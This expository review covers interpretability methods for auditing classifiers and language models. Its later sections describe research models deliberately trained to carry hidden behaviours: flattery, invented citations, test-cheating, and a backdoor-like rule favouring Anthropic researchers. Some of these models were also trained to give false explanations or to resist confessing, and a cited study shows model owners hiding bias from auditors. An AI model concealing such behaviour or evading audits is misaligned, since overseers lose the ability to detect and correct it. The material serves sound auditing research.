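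*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the pictures used. It tested pictures that each combined two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed on this task, so the checks give no general reason to prefer one over the other. The original tests still prove that a map can look sensible when the network has learned nothing. But passing them doesn't guarantee that a map will reveal a shortcut, because a map can depend on the weights and still miss it.

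### Shortcuts planted on purpose

The horse and COVID-19 cases are successes, so we can't learn from them how many shortcuts the same methods miss. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues planted the shortcuts themselves. In one experiment, they pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of all the pre-puberty children in a dataset, then trained a network to sort X-rays by bone age. Other versions used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They repeated the experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

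To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the mark to pictures that the network had placed in other categories. They called the network "spurious" if more than 85% of these pictures then moved to the marked category, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did so for every mark and category. They compared its heatmaps with an ideal map that highlights only the mark. On their similarity scale, random pictures score close to 0 and anything above 0.75 is high. The tag gave these results:

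| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag both when a network relies on it and when the network ignores it, and for dogs the difference in highlighting is negligible. An auditor therefore learns almost nothing from seeing a bright tag on a map of a dog. Guided backpropagation highlights the tag most strongly in both kinds of network, probably because the tag has sharp edges, which this method tends to trace whatever the network has learned. Reliance on the blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the four methods reliably exposed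 it.

An auditor is usually in a worse position, because the available pictures may not contain the mark. A map of an X-ray without a tag cannot highlight the tag. Maps of such X-rays from the faulty and sound networks differed somewhat, but an auditor has only one network and no reason to attribute any feature of its map to a missing tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it missed the blur. If the user tested only medical concepts, the results for the faulty network looked like those for the sound one. Influence functions, which rank the training pictures by their effect on a prediction, helped only if the user chose a test picture that contained the mark.

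They then gave some of these tools to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants examined a dog breed classifier and rated whether they would recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned half of the groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
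|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV made people slightly less willing to recommend it, but their median response of 3 was not a rejection. Radiologists might do better with X-rays than these participants did with dog images, since they know which parts of an X-ray should matter.

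These results show that confirming a suspected shortcut is feasible, at least if it is visible, but finding an unsuspected one is much harder. Auditors need the most help with the harder task, because someone who already suspects the tag doesn't need a heatmap and can erase the tag and run the model again.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a later, more encouraging result about training data. Researchers planted a coloured patch in pictures of sheep and trained a network that came to rely on it. Maps of a test picture without the patch could not show the problem, but the training pictures that most influenced the prediction were sheep with the patch. The method can also highlight the influential part of each training picture. The auditor therefore doesn't have to follow Adebayo and colleagues' advice to start from a test picture that contains the shortcut. Someone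 still has to notice what the influential pictures have in common, which is easy for a conspicuous patch and harder for a slight difference in contrast.

### What attribution scores leave open

Better software may not solve the problem, because some widely used scores don't contain the information an auditor wants. For example, the two-unit network outputs 0 at both (1,1) and (0,0). Integrated Gradients and SHAP divide the difference between these two outputs among the inputs. Because the difference is zero and the inputs are interchangeable, each input gets a score of zero, even though switching off either one alone changes the output.

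Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result about such methods. It covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores φ₁, φ₂, … add up to the difference between the output and the average output on a set of reference inputs, called the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

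It is linear if, for any model that adds together a separate function of each input, every input gets the same score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorem concerns how the output responds when one input varies within a small distance δ of its current value. It requires two assumptions. First, the baseline must include some values outside this range, as an all-black picture usually does. Second, the possible models must include functions that behave in any way of interest inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

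A model with one input is enough to show how the proof works. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, then by completeness the score must be f(2) − f(0).

| Model | f(0) | f(2) | Score | Does a small change near 2 affect the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| f(x) = \|x − 1\| | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| f(x) = x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

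The score is the same for models that respond to the input and models that don't, so nobody can work out the last column from it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for every possible score and every pair of behaviours, also when there are many inputs. Suppose an auditor uses a rule that turns scores into a verdict. Its sensitivity is the probability of flagging a model that depends on the input, and its specificity is the probability of clearing one that doesn't, both in the worst case. Then

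specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule guaranteed to flag 90% of dependent models may therefore clear only 10% of independent ones, which is no better than flagging 90% of all models at random.

This describes the worst case, and the methods might work better on networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, then varying one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. On tables of data, simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did much better, as expected for small changes. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

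However, the image experiments examined single pixels, and an auditor usually cares about larger objects. A hospital tag covers many pixels, and removing it is more than a small change. Attribution can still suggest what to test, as the heatmaps of the COVID-19 networks did when they pointed to markers that affected the output. But the theorem rules out treating an attribution score as proof that a model does or doesn't depend on an input.

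Querying the model directly can provide that proof. Suppose the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n randomly chosen test values within the range will detect a response of at least ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. The cost grows exponentially if the response may require several inputs to change together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a 90% chance, and the same reasoning gives about 200 million for 20 pixels. An auditor with a definite suspicion avoids most of this cost by making one realistic edit, such as erasing the tag, to each of a few hundred pictures. But no auditor can try every possible edit.

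It is also harder to tell which inputs a model relies on when the inputs are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. Because equally accurate models can rely on different inputs, a faithful ranking may change when the developer retrains the model, and a stable ranking must be wrong for some of the models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attribution fails even for very simple functions of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs together. Grouping suits images because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object.

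All of this assumes that the model's owner is honest. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that an owner can keep a model's bias out of its LIME and SHAP explanations. These methods explain a model by testing it on altered inputs, which often look unlike real ones. The owner can therefore add a detector that sends these inputs to an unbiased model, while still using the biased one on real people. An auditor who uses realistic inputs is harder to fool this way.

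### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Most methods for detecting shortcuts in individual pictures still rely on heatmap tools such as Grad-CAM, according to *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025). The paper's method instead discards parts of the picture inside a vision transformer and records which parts most affect the prediction. This is closer to an experiment on the model, though it still starts from a picture that contains the shortcut.

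Other researchers have tried to automate the search for possible shortcuts. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that lists hypotheses about a classifier, such as a preference for white dogs, and tests them on images. It revises the list after each experiment and reports a bias only when several experiments support it. Adebayo's and Bilodeau's results are both reasons to combine a source of hypotheses with direct queries to the classifier, as this agent does. The agent can still miss any shortcut that isn't among its hypotheses.

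*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) identifies possible shortcuts by mapping the connections between concepts inside the vision transformer ViT-B/16, then looking for concepts that the model uses for a class but that rarely occur with that class in unbiased pictures. Without a person inspecting heatmaps, this method found that the model associated graffiti with freight cars and bird feeders with hummingbirds. Earlier researchers had already found both associations, which makes the results credible but doesn't show how many unknown shortcuts the method would find or miss. The method also requires a reasonable idea of what unbiased pictures contain.

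*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (2026) measured both misses and false alarms in a test with shortcuts planted in sound recordings. The models learned four of the five shortcuts. The system looked for recurring sounds in the parts of the recordings that mattered most and described them in words. It clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts, but described the fourth, which was wind, as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models without a shortcut. This is a better result than Adebayo and colleagues had for images, but it is based on very few cases and doesn't show that the same approach works for images.

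*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study a classifier that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in X-rays. Every pneumothorax case in its training data also has a chest drain. The drain is a treatment, so a classifier that detects the drain instead of the disease would miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. An AI model looks at the parts of X-rays that activate each autoencoder feature and scores the feature from 0 (a sign of the disease) to 10 (a shortcut). Because the AI model's instructions mention chest drains, the test can show only that the method confirms a shortcut researchers already suspect, not that it would find one without the hint.

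The planted shortcuts used in tests have also improved. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses a coloured square, a misleading background and a colour cast over the whole image, and varies how often each matches the label. A method that works only on the square would be of little use for the sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx. Even for markers on chest X-rays, researchers know more about the fact that classifiers rely on them than about why. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) says that the mechanism of shortcut learning in medical AI is not well established, although the behaviour is.

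A classifier can also inherit shortcuts from the model it is built on. Developers now often start from a foundation model, which has learned general features from unlabeled data. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found that shortcuts are widespread in models trained this way, so many classifiers built on the same foundation model may share the same shortcut.

### Race in medical images

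Unlike a tag, race has no definite place in a picture. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally considered impossible. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from other hospitals.

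The researchers tested whether known differences between patients could explain how the networks predicted race. Predicting race from body-mass index gave an AUC of only 0.55, and from disease labels at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks could also predict race from some filtered images that no longer looked like X-rays to the radiologists on the team. Even when X-rays were reduced to 4 by 4 pixels, the predictions were slightly better than chance.

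Saliency maps did not help. When the researchers covered the regions that the maps highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. If the information is spread throughout the image, an auditor can't identify it from a map of its location. An auditor also can't measure the dependence by changing only race, since nobody knows how to make that edit to an X-ray.

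The finding may not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and did poorly at a second institution. Its experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

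Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to recognise race, which showed that the information is available but not whether a network trained to diagnose disease uses it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues investigated this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), using 3,456 networks trained on chest X-rays from Boston. After training each network to detect a disease, they froze its internal features and trained a probe to predict age, race or sex from them. They also compared how often the network wrongly cleared sick patients in different groups, which is one part of equalized odds.

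The probes worked well. The networks were also unfair, with some error rates differing by as much as 30 percentage points between age groups. Networks whose features revealed more about a characteristic tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five cases reported. Yang and colleagues' attempts to remove this information are better evidence that the networks use it. One method trains the network so that a second network cannot identify the patient's group from the first one's features. This and other corrections nearly eliminated some gaps, including one of 20 points between old and young patients with an enlarged heart, and overall performance fell only slightly.

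Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks that performed better in Boston also performed better elsewhere, but the same was not true of fairness. In 5 of 16 combinations of a task and a characteristic, the networks that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere. In another three, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. In a separate example, a network trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly cleared sick men and women at almost the same rate there. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men. An audit at one hospital is therefore limited evidence of how fair a network will be at another.

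The probes, which need access to a network's internals, were a better guide to choosing a fair network than error rates were. Across 42 tests on outside data, networks whose features revealed the least about patients' groups were fairer on average than networks with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups at the original hospital. The evidence is thinner for race than for age and sex, because only one of the outside datasets recorded race. Removing demographic information has drawbacks. Fairer networks tended to have larger differences between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease, and for some diseases the demographic characteristic is medically relevant, as sex is for breast cancer.

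The problem remains in larger models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a leading foundation model for chest X-rays with board-certified radiologists. The model's features contained much more information about race than the radiologists could see in the same images. The model also missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and these differences were larger than the radiologists'.

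## Auditing language models for bias and hidden behaviour

An auditor can ask a language model why it gave an answer, which isn't possible with an X-ray classifier, and can reword the prompt to see whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues doubt that behavioural tests are enough, because a deceptive model could pass them. For the same reason, many researchers want tools that read a model's weights and activations. Experiments can measure whether these tools add anything to questioning the model, though the measurement is easy to get wrong.

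### The elicitation confounder

A white-box tool may seem to help auditors only because it draws out what prompting would also have revealed. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. Suppose a model rejects loan applications for a hidden reason, and auditors identify the reason in 40% of cases without a white-box tool and in 60% with one. If the model would have stated its reason when asked, one more question might have worked just as well, so the higher rate would not by itself show that the tool had found something inside the model.

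They also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let D be the questions and answers that the auditor has seen, V any explanation that the model has given, X a new input, Y the model's answer to it, and W the tool's output. For an auditor who makes the best possible use of everything available,

gain in accuracy from W ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

where I is the information that W adds about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. If V states the model's rule in full, I is zero and the tool adds nothing, however accurately it reads the activations. If W adds 0.02 nats (0.69 nats would settle an even yes-or-no question), the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

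Auditors may overlook information in the answers they already have. A tool that repeats that information can help, but so might rereading the transcript. In a fair test of the tool, the comparison group should therefore have the same answers and make a serious attempt at prompting the model.

### Finding bias by changing the input or the activations

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that language models making hiring decisions favoured Black and female candidates when given the kind of detail a real employer would supply. This happened even when the models were instructed not to discriminate, although earlier tests had suggested that a short instruction of this kind could remove race and gender bias. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks reduced it by finding directions for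 race and gender in the models' activations and neutralising them.

In this case a more realistic prompt exposed the bias, and the internal edit remedied it. For auditing, the result mainly supports using better input tests. The edit also provides causal evidence that the models used the two directions, since neutralising them changed the decisions.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses a similar edit to measure bias. A typical black-box audit changes "male" to "female" in an application and compares the results. But a model can also infer gender from names, jobs and turns of phrase, and nobody can list all of these cues. Cyberey and colleagues therefore vary the model's internal representation of gender and leave the text unchanged.

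To find a direction for gender, they run the model on sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect gender stereotypes. Each sentence's score is the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to "female" and "male" after processing it. They subtract the average activation for neutral sentences from each activation, then combine the results using the scores as weights, so that strongly gendered sentences count most. This yields one candidate direction per layer, and they use a second set of sentences to choose the layer and decide how to scale the direction. For race, they use texts in two dialects, African American Language and White Mainstream English.

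They then vary the concept in two steps. If h is an activation, h₀ the average for neutral sentences and v the direction with length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − ρv + λkv, where ρ = (h − h₀) · v

The term ρv is the gender signal already present, so subtracting it makes the input neutral. The term λkv then adds a chosen amount of gender signal, with λ running from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. The constant k scales this range to match the strength of the gender signals the model normally produces.

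For example, let v = (1, 0), h₀ = (1, 2), h = (3, 4) and k = 2. Then ρ is 2 and the neutral activation is (1, 4). Setting λ to 0.5 gives (2, 4), and setting it to −1 gives (−1, 4). The second number, which represents everything else about the applicant, doesn't change. The researchers record the model's decision at each value of λ and fit a straight line, whose slope is the bias score. The approach adapts TCAV, one of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested on images.

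Cyberey and colleagues tried steering on four simulated tasks. In college admissions and medical questions, steering and input tests both showed little bias, usually less than 1 point, so steering doesn't show bias everywhere. In credit scoring, the two methods often gave different results. The table shows how much more likely each model was to rate women than men as bad risks, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean that the model was more likely to rate men as bad risks.

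| Model | Application states gender | Application has a strongly gendered name | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B, adapted for finance | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

For the fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, all three scores were between −0.9 and −1.8. The steering column gives the change per unit of λ, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. If the response is linear, going from fully masculine to fully feminine changes the rating by twice that amount.

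To check the steering results, the researchers added first names from US birth records to 1,000 loan applications that didn't mention gender. Names given more often to girls tended to produce a more feminine internal signal in the models, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82. Llama's bias came close to the steering estimate with names given almost exclusively to one sex, but shrank to −1.26 when the test included all names that were more than 90% male or female.

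This is good evidence that the credit models have a gender bias, and that a test with stated gender understates it or, for the finance model, shows it in the opposite direction. An auditor with black-box access could have found the bias by choosing the right names, but steering meant the auditor did not have to guess that names were the cue to test. Steering may also be harder for developers to prepare for, since they can train a model to do well on the input tests they expect.

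A second check was whether steering disturbs anything besides gender. For each of the other inputs, such as credit history, the researchers computed

S = Var( E[y | x] ) / Var(y)

which is the share of the variation in the model's ratings y that the input x explains by itself. Among the five most important inputs, steering changed this share by at most 0.01, while adding names changed it by up to 0.07. By this measure steering isolates gender better than names do.

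The results on race are harder to interpret. In one task, models decided whether to convict a defendant from a single utterance. Switching the utterance from White Mainstream English to African American Language raised the conviction rate by about 3 points for Saul-7B, a model adapted for law. Steering towards "black" gave a score of almost 20, but a second direction, derived from texts in which people wrote from the perspective of their own or another racial identity, gave a score below 5. Cyberey and colleagues attribute the gap to the two directions coming from different layers with different scaling.

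Stating the defendant's race in the prompt had the opposite effect, making all four models tested 6 to 15 points less likely to convict defendants described as black. Steering towards "black", however, made all four more likely to convict. The researchers suggest that the models associate the dialect texts with racial groups differently from the datasets' labels. Alternatively, the direction may partly track something that accompanies dialect, such as informal writing. An auditor could therefore report that Saul-7B is biased against black defendants by 20 points or in their favour by 15, depending on the method. Examining the model's internals did not establish which figure describes its effect on real defendants.

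Such directions also may not work beyond the texts and task that produced them. For the three models other than Saul-7B, the two directions for race gave similar conviction scores, such as 6.6 and 6.4 for Ministral-8B. But Cyberey and colleagues cite Nguyen and Tan, who reduced biased decisions by editing a model's representation of race, yet found little evidence that one such representation works across tasks.

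### Hidden decision rules

In a bias audit, the auditor already suspects that a particular concept influences the model's decisions. *Pando* tests whether tools can reveal what a model's decisions depend on when the auditor has no such suspicion. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, to follow randomly generated decision trees, each using one to four of ten inputs. In one scenario, the model reads a car's brand, colour, price and seven other properties and decides whether to buy it.

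A third of the models also learned to give a true explanation of their rule. Another third learned to give a confident but false explanation that names only irrelevant inputs, and the rest learned to answer without explaining. An AI auditor received ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool. It wrote down a rule, and a second AI system used it to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. The prompting baseline started the model's reply with its answer and the word "because", then let the model finish the sentence.

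| Extra information for the auditor | Accuracy, no explanations | Accuracy, true explanations | Accuracy, false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Continuation after "because" | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
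| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

RelP modifies the backward pass that computes the gradient, much as layer-wise relevance propagation does for images. The logit lens applies the model's last step to the activations of an earlier layer to show which words they make most likely. Circuit tracing follows influence from one internal feature to another.

When the models explained themselves truthfully, prompting was the best method on average. When they explained nothing or gave false explanations, RelP and the gradient beat the examples alone by about 3 to 5 points, and the other tools made almost no difference. The advantage was largest when examples were scarce. With only three examples, RelP led by about 10 points.

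Zhong and colleagues also did about as well as the gradient without access to the model's internals. They used a simple program that takes a vote among many decision trees consistent with the ten examples, and it scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three groups. But the program had the advantage of assuming, correctly, that the rule is a tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

RelP was more useful for identifying which inputs a rule uses. It raised the auditor's score from 61.6% to 78.4% for models without explanations, on a scale that penalises both missed and wrongly named inputs. For rules with four inputs, the score rose from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%, because the auditor still had to guess the cut-offs and their combinations from ten examples. This is encouraging for bias audits, where learning that a rule uses race may matter more than recovering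 the exact rule.

The other tools may have failed because a model given text about a black BMW represents the colour and the brand whether or not its rule uses them. A tool that reports what the activations represent will therefore pick up both in either case. For 80 of the car models, Zhong and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in each tool's scores came from which input was being scored, and how much more came from whether the rule used that input.

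| Tool | Variation due to which input it is | Additional variation due to use in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Gradient applied to autoencoder features | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens mostly reflected which property was being examined. The gradient comes closer to measuring how the answer responds to each input, which is what the auditor wants to know. This fits Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that plain gradients sometimes do well on tables of data, where each input has its own meaning. The autoencoder features carried almost no information about either the property or the answer's response to the inputs. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours and $600 looking for a better method. It ran 78 experiments, but its best method beat RelP by only 1 to 2 points.

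However, the test gives white-box tools an advantage because the auditor receives random examples and cannot choose them. Normally, someone with black-box access can take one car and change one property at a time. Changing each of the ten inputs once takes eleven queries, including one for the original car, though this can miss inputs that matter only in combination. The results therefore apply best to audits in which queries are scarce or the auditor can't control them.

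### Behaviours planted in larger models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a more open-ended task. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some copies learned their behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had shown it.

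Many of the models revealed their hidden behaviours when asked, which would have made the audits too easy, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder training used examples of evasive answers, and the stricter training also penalised the models for revealing the behaviours. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two kinds of training against revealing them gave 56 models.

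An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then chatted with each model, with or without an extra tool, and listed ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right, and the researchers repeated each audit 16 times. With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

In the three most successful tools, a helper model writes many varied openings, the audited model continues them, and the agent reads the results. In the best version, which succeeded 58.0% of the time, the audited model continues plain text outside the usual chat format. In the second, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2%), and in the third, it continues a reply that the helper started (51.6%). Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat, at 34.5–35.0%. The agent could have written good openings itself but seldom did.

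White-box tools did less well, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table shows averages across five of these tools.

| Model learned the behaviour from | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Change of less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stricter | Down 3.5 points |
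| Conversations | Stricter | Down 3.8 points |

The one clear gain may also be somewhat overstated, because Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of the 28 models with the milder training, and the tools may suit those models better than others. On the models that learned from conversations and received the stricter training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and most did worse.

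One of the behaviours, scepticism about regulating AI, illustrates the elicitation confounder. In a model that learned it from documents and received the milder training, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 when sparse autoencoder features were added. That is a large improvement, but the agent did better with either of two prompting tools, finding the behaviour in 15 runs. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with another white-box tool, the activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

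Another behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the agent find it. When the audited model had to write the user's messages, it often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test. With the milder training, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the model that learned from documents and 14 of 16 on the one that learned from conversations. The behaviour resembles a backdoor, and the agent found it through prompting without knowing the trigger in advance.

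White-box tools sometimes failed even when they found relevant evidence. In a model that cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code, the autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Other tools misled the agent. Steering a model towards "honesty" often made it admit to faults it did not have. The agent wasted effort on these, and success fell to 22.3% with this tool.

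These failures are partly due to the agent's limitations, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence. But it would probably also be better at questioning the model, so the gap between white-box tools and prompting may not close.

### How training affects the test

Given the differences among the *AuditBench* models, such tests may reveal more about how researchers plant a fault than about the tools. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines this possibility. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault, named by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

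The training for *Pando* damaged the models in ways unrelated to the hidden rule. In a sample of 80 models that had learned to answer without explaining, the average score for ordinary conversation was 86% of the original Gemma's, but the score for how natural their written reasoning looked was only 47%. One of the models produced nothing when asked to justify a decision.

Wang and colleagues retrained the models to follow the same rules with a different method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and most of the damage disappeared. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but the damage may partly explain the logit lens's poor result in *Pando*. The logit lens might still have done worse than the gradient on undamaged models.

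They then built models with more realistic faults. Copies of Llama-3.1-8B learned to favour rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. To limit the damage, the researchers also tried mixing the original model's weights with the trained ones:

W = (1 − q) · W(original) + q · W(trained)

For one model with the age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the rate of biased answers about the same and brought the model's medical knowledge and written reasoning closer to the original model's. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak for the model to be useful in the study.

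An AI auditor examined 163 of these models three times each. It saw ten biased answers and could ask further questions. It could also use one of three white-box tools: "honesty" steering, sparse autoencoder features, or the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. Another AI system then scored the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5.

The auditor found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three tools helped with race, but steering lowered the average score for age by 0.21. An experiment on only one bias could therefore have made steering look either helpful or harmful.

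Prompting also had uneven results, because some models openly used the bias in their written reasoning, for instance by citing the patient's race as grounds for a lower dose. The more often a model did this, the better the auditor did without any white-box tool, with a correlation of 0.79. The researchers had trained the models only to give biased answers, not to be open about the bias.

The tools did not consistently score better on more realistic models. Among the models with the race bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias in those that kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among the models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those that remained better at conversation (−0.40). So Wang and colleagues' quality checks can identify damaged models, but nobody can yet use them to correct a tool's score for the damage.

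### Behaviour that nobody planted

The studies of planted faults don't show whether the tools help with behaviour that arises by itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026) tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They started from the idea that a good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model would do in slightly different circumstances.

In one example, Gemma-3-27B describes a short piece of code that returns a random whole number. Called with 10 and 2, the code returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. The code calls its two values "max" and "min" but doesn't use them that way. When the researchers' AI system renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

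The system found thousands of surprising behaviours, most of them in real conversations between people and chatbots. For each one, it edited the prompt in several ways, generated new responses and measured how often the behaviour occurred. The researchers then turned these experiments into a test. An AI predictor reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then judges whether the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. The correct answer is "yes" if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it changed by 15 or less.

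The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, worked either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools that read the model's activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. None of the tools improved the predictions for either main model, Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, changing the number of queries and the amount of text examined moved the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, no more than chance could explain. Two other companies' models did no better as predictors. An AI agent also spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools, but this did not help.

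The tools changed some of the predictor's answers, for better or worse, so it did not simply ignore them. The problem is more likely that the tools described what was present but not what caused what. For the code example, a useful output would link the names "max" and "min" to the error. A review of the natural-language autoencoder's outputs for edits that did change the behaviour found an explicit statement of cause and effect for only 0.6% of the claims. The logit lens had a similar weakness in *Pando*, where it reflected the inputs but not whether the rule used them.

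This also suggests why success in finding planted faults may not carry over to other faults. Narrow training often leaves a trace unrelated to the conversation. For example, if researchers train a model to keep a secret word, the concept may be active even when nobody has mentioned anything like it. An auditor can find it by looking for concepts that don't fit the conversation. In the code example, the names that cause the error are already in the prompt, so an auditor learns nothing new by finding that the model represents them.

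For these three tools, then, the gains on planted faults did not carry over to this test. The question is still open for gradient methods, because the gains in *Pando* came from gradients, and Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations. They also excluded steering and ablation, reasoning that intervening in the model comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess. That is fair for a prediction test, but an actual auditor may intervene freely. In the credit-scoring results, steering helped with a bias that nobody had planted, though the auditor had to name gender first.

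An auditor could also answer every question in the test by editing the prompt, for about $1 to $2 per full investigation, so these cases don't require white-box tools. The tools are most valuable where no clean prompt edit exists, such as when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. The researchers regard their result as a bad sign for these harder cases, but it isn't direct evidence about them.

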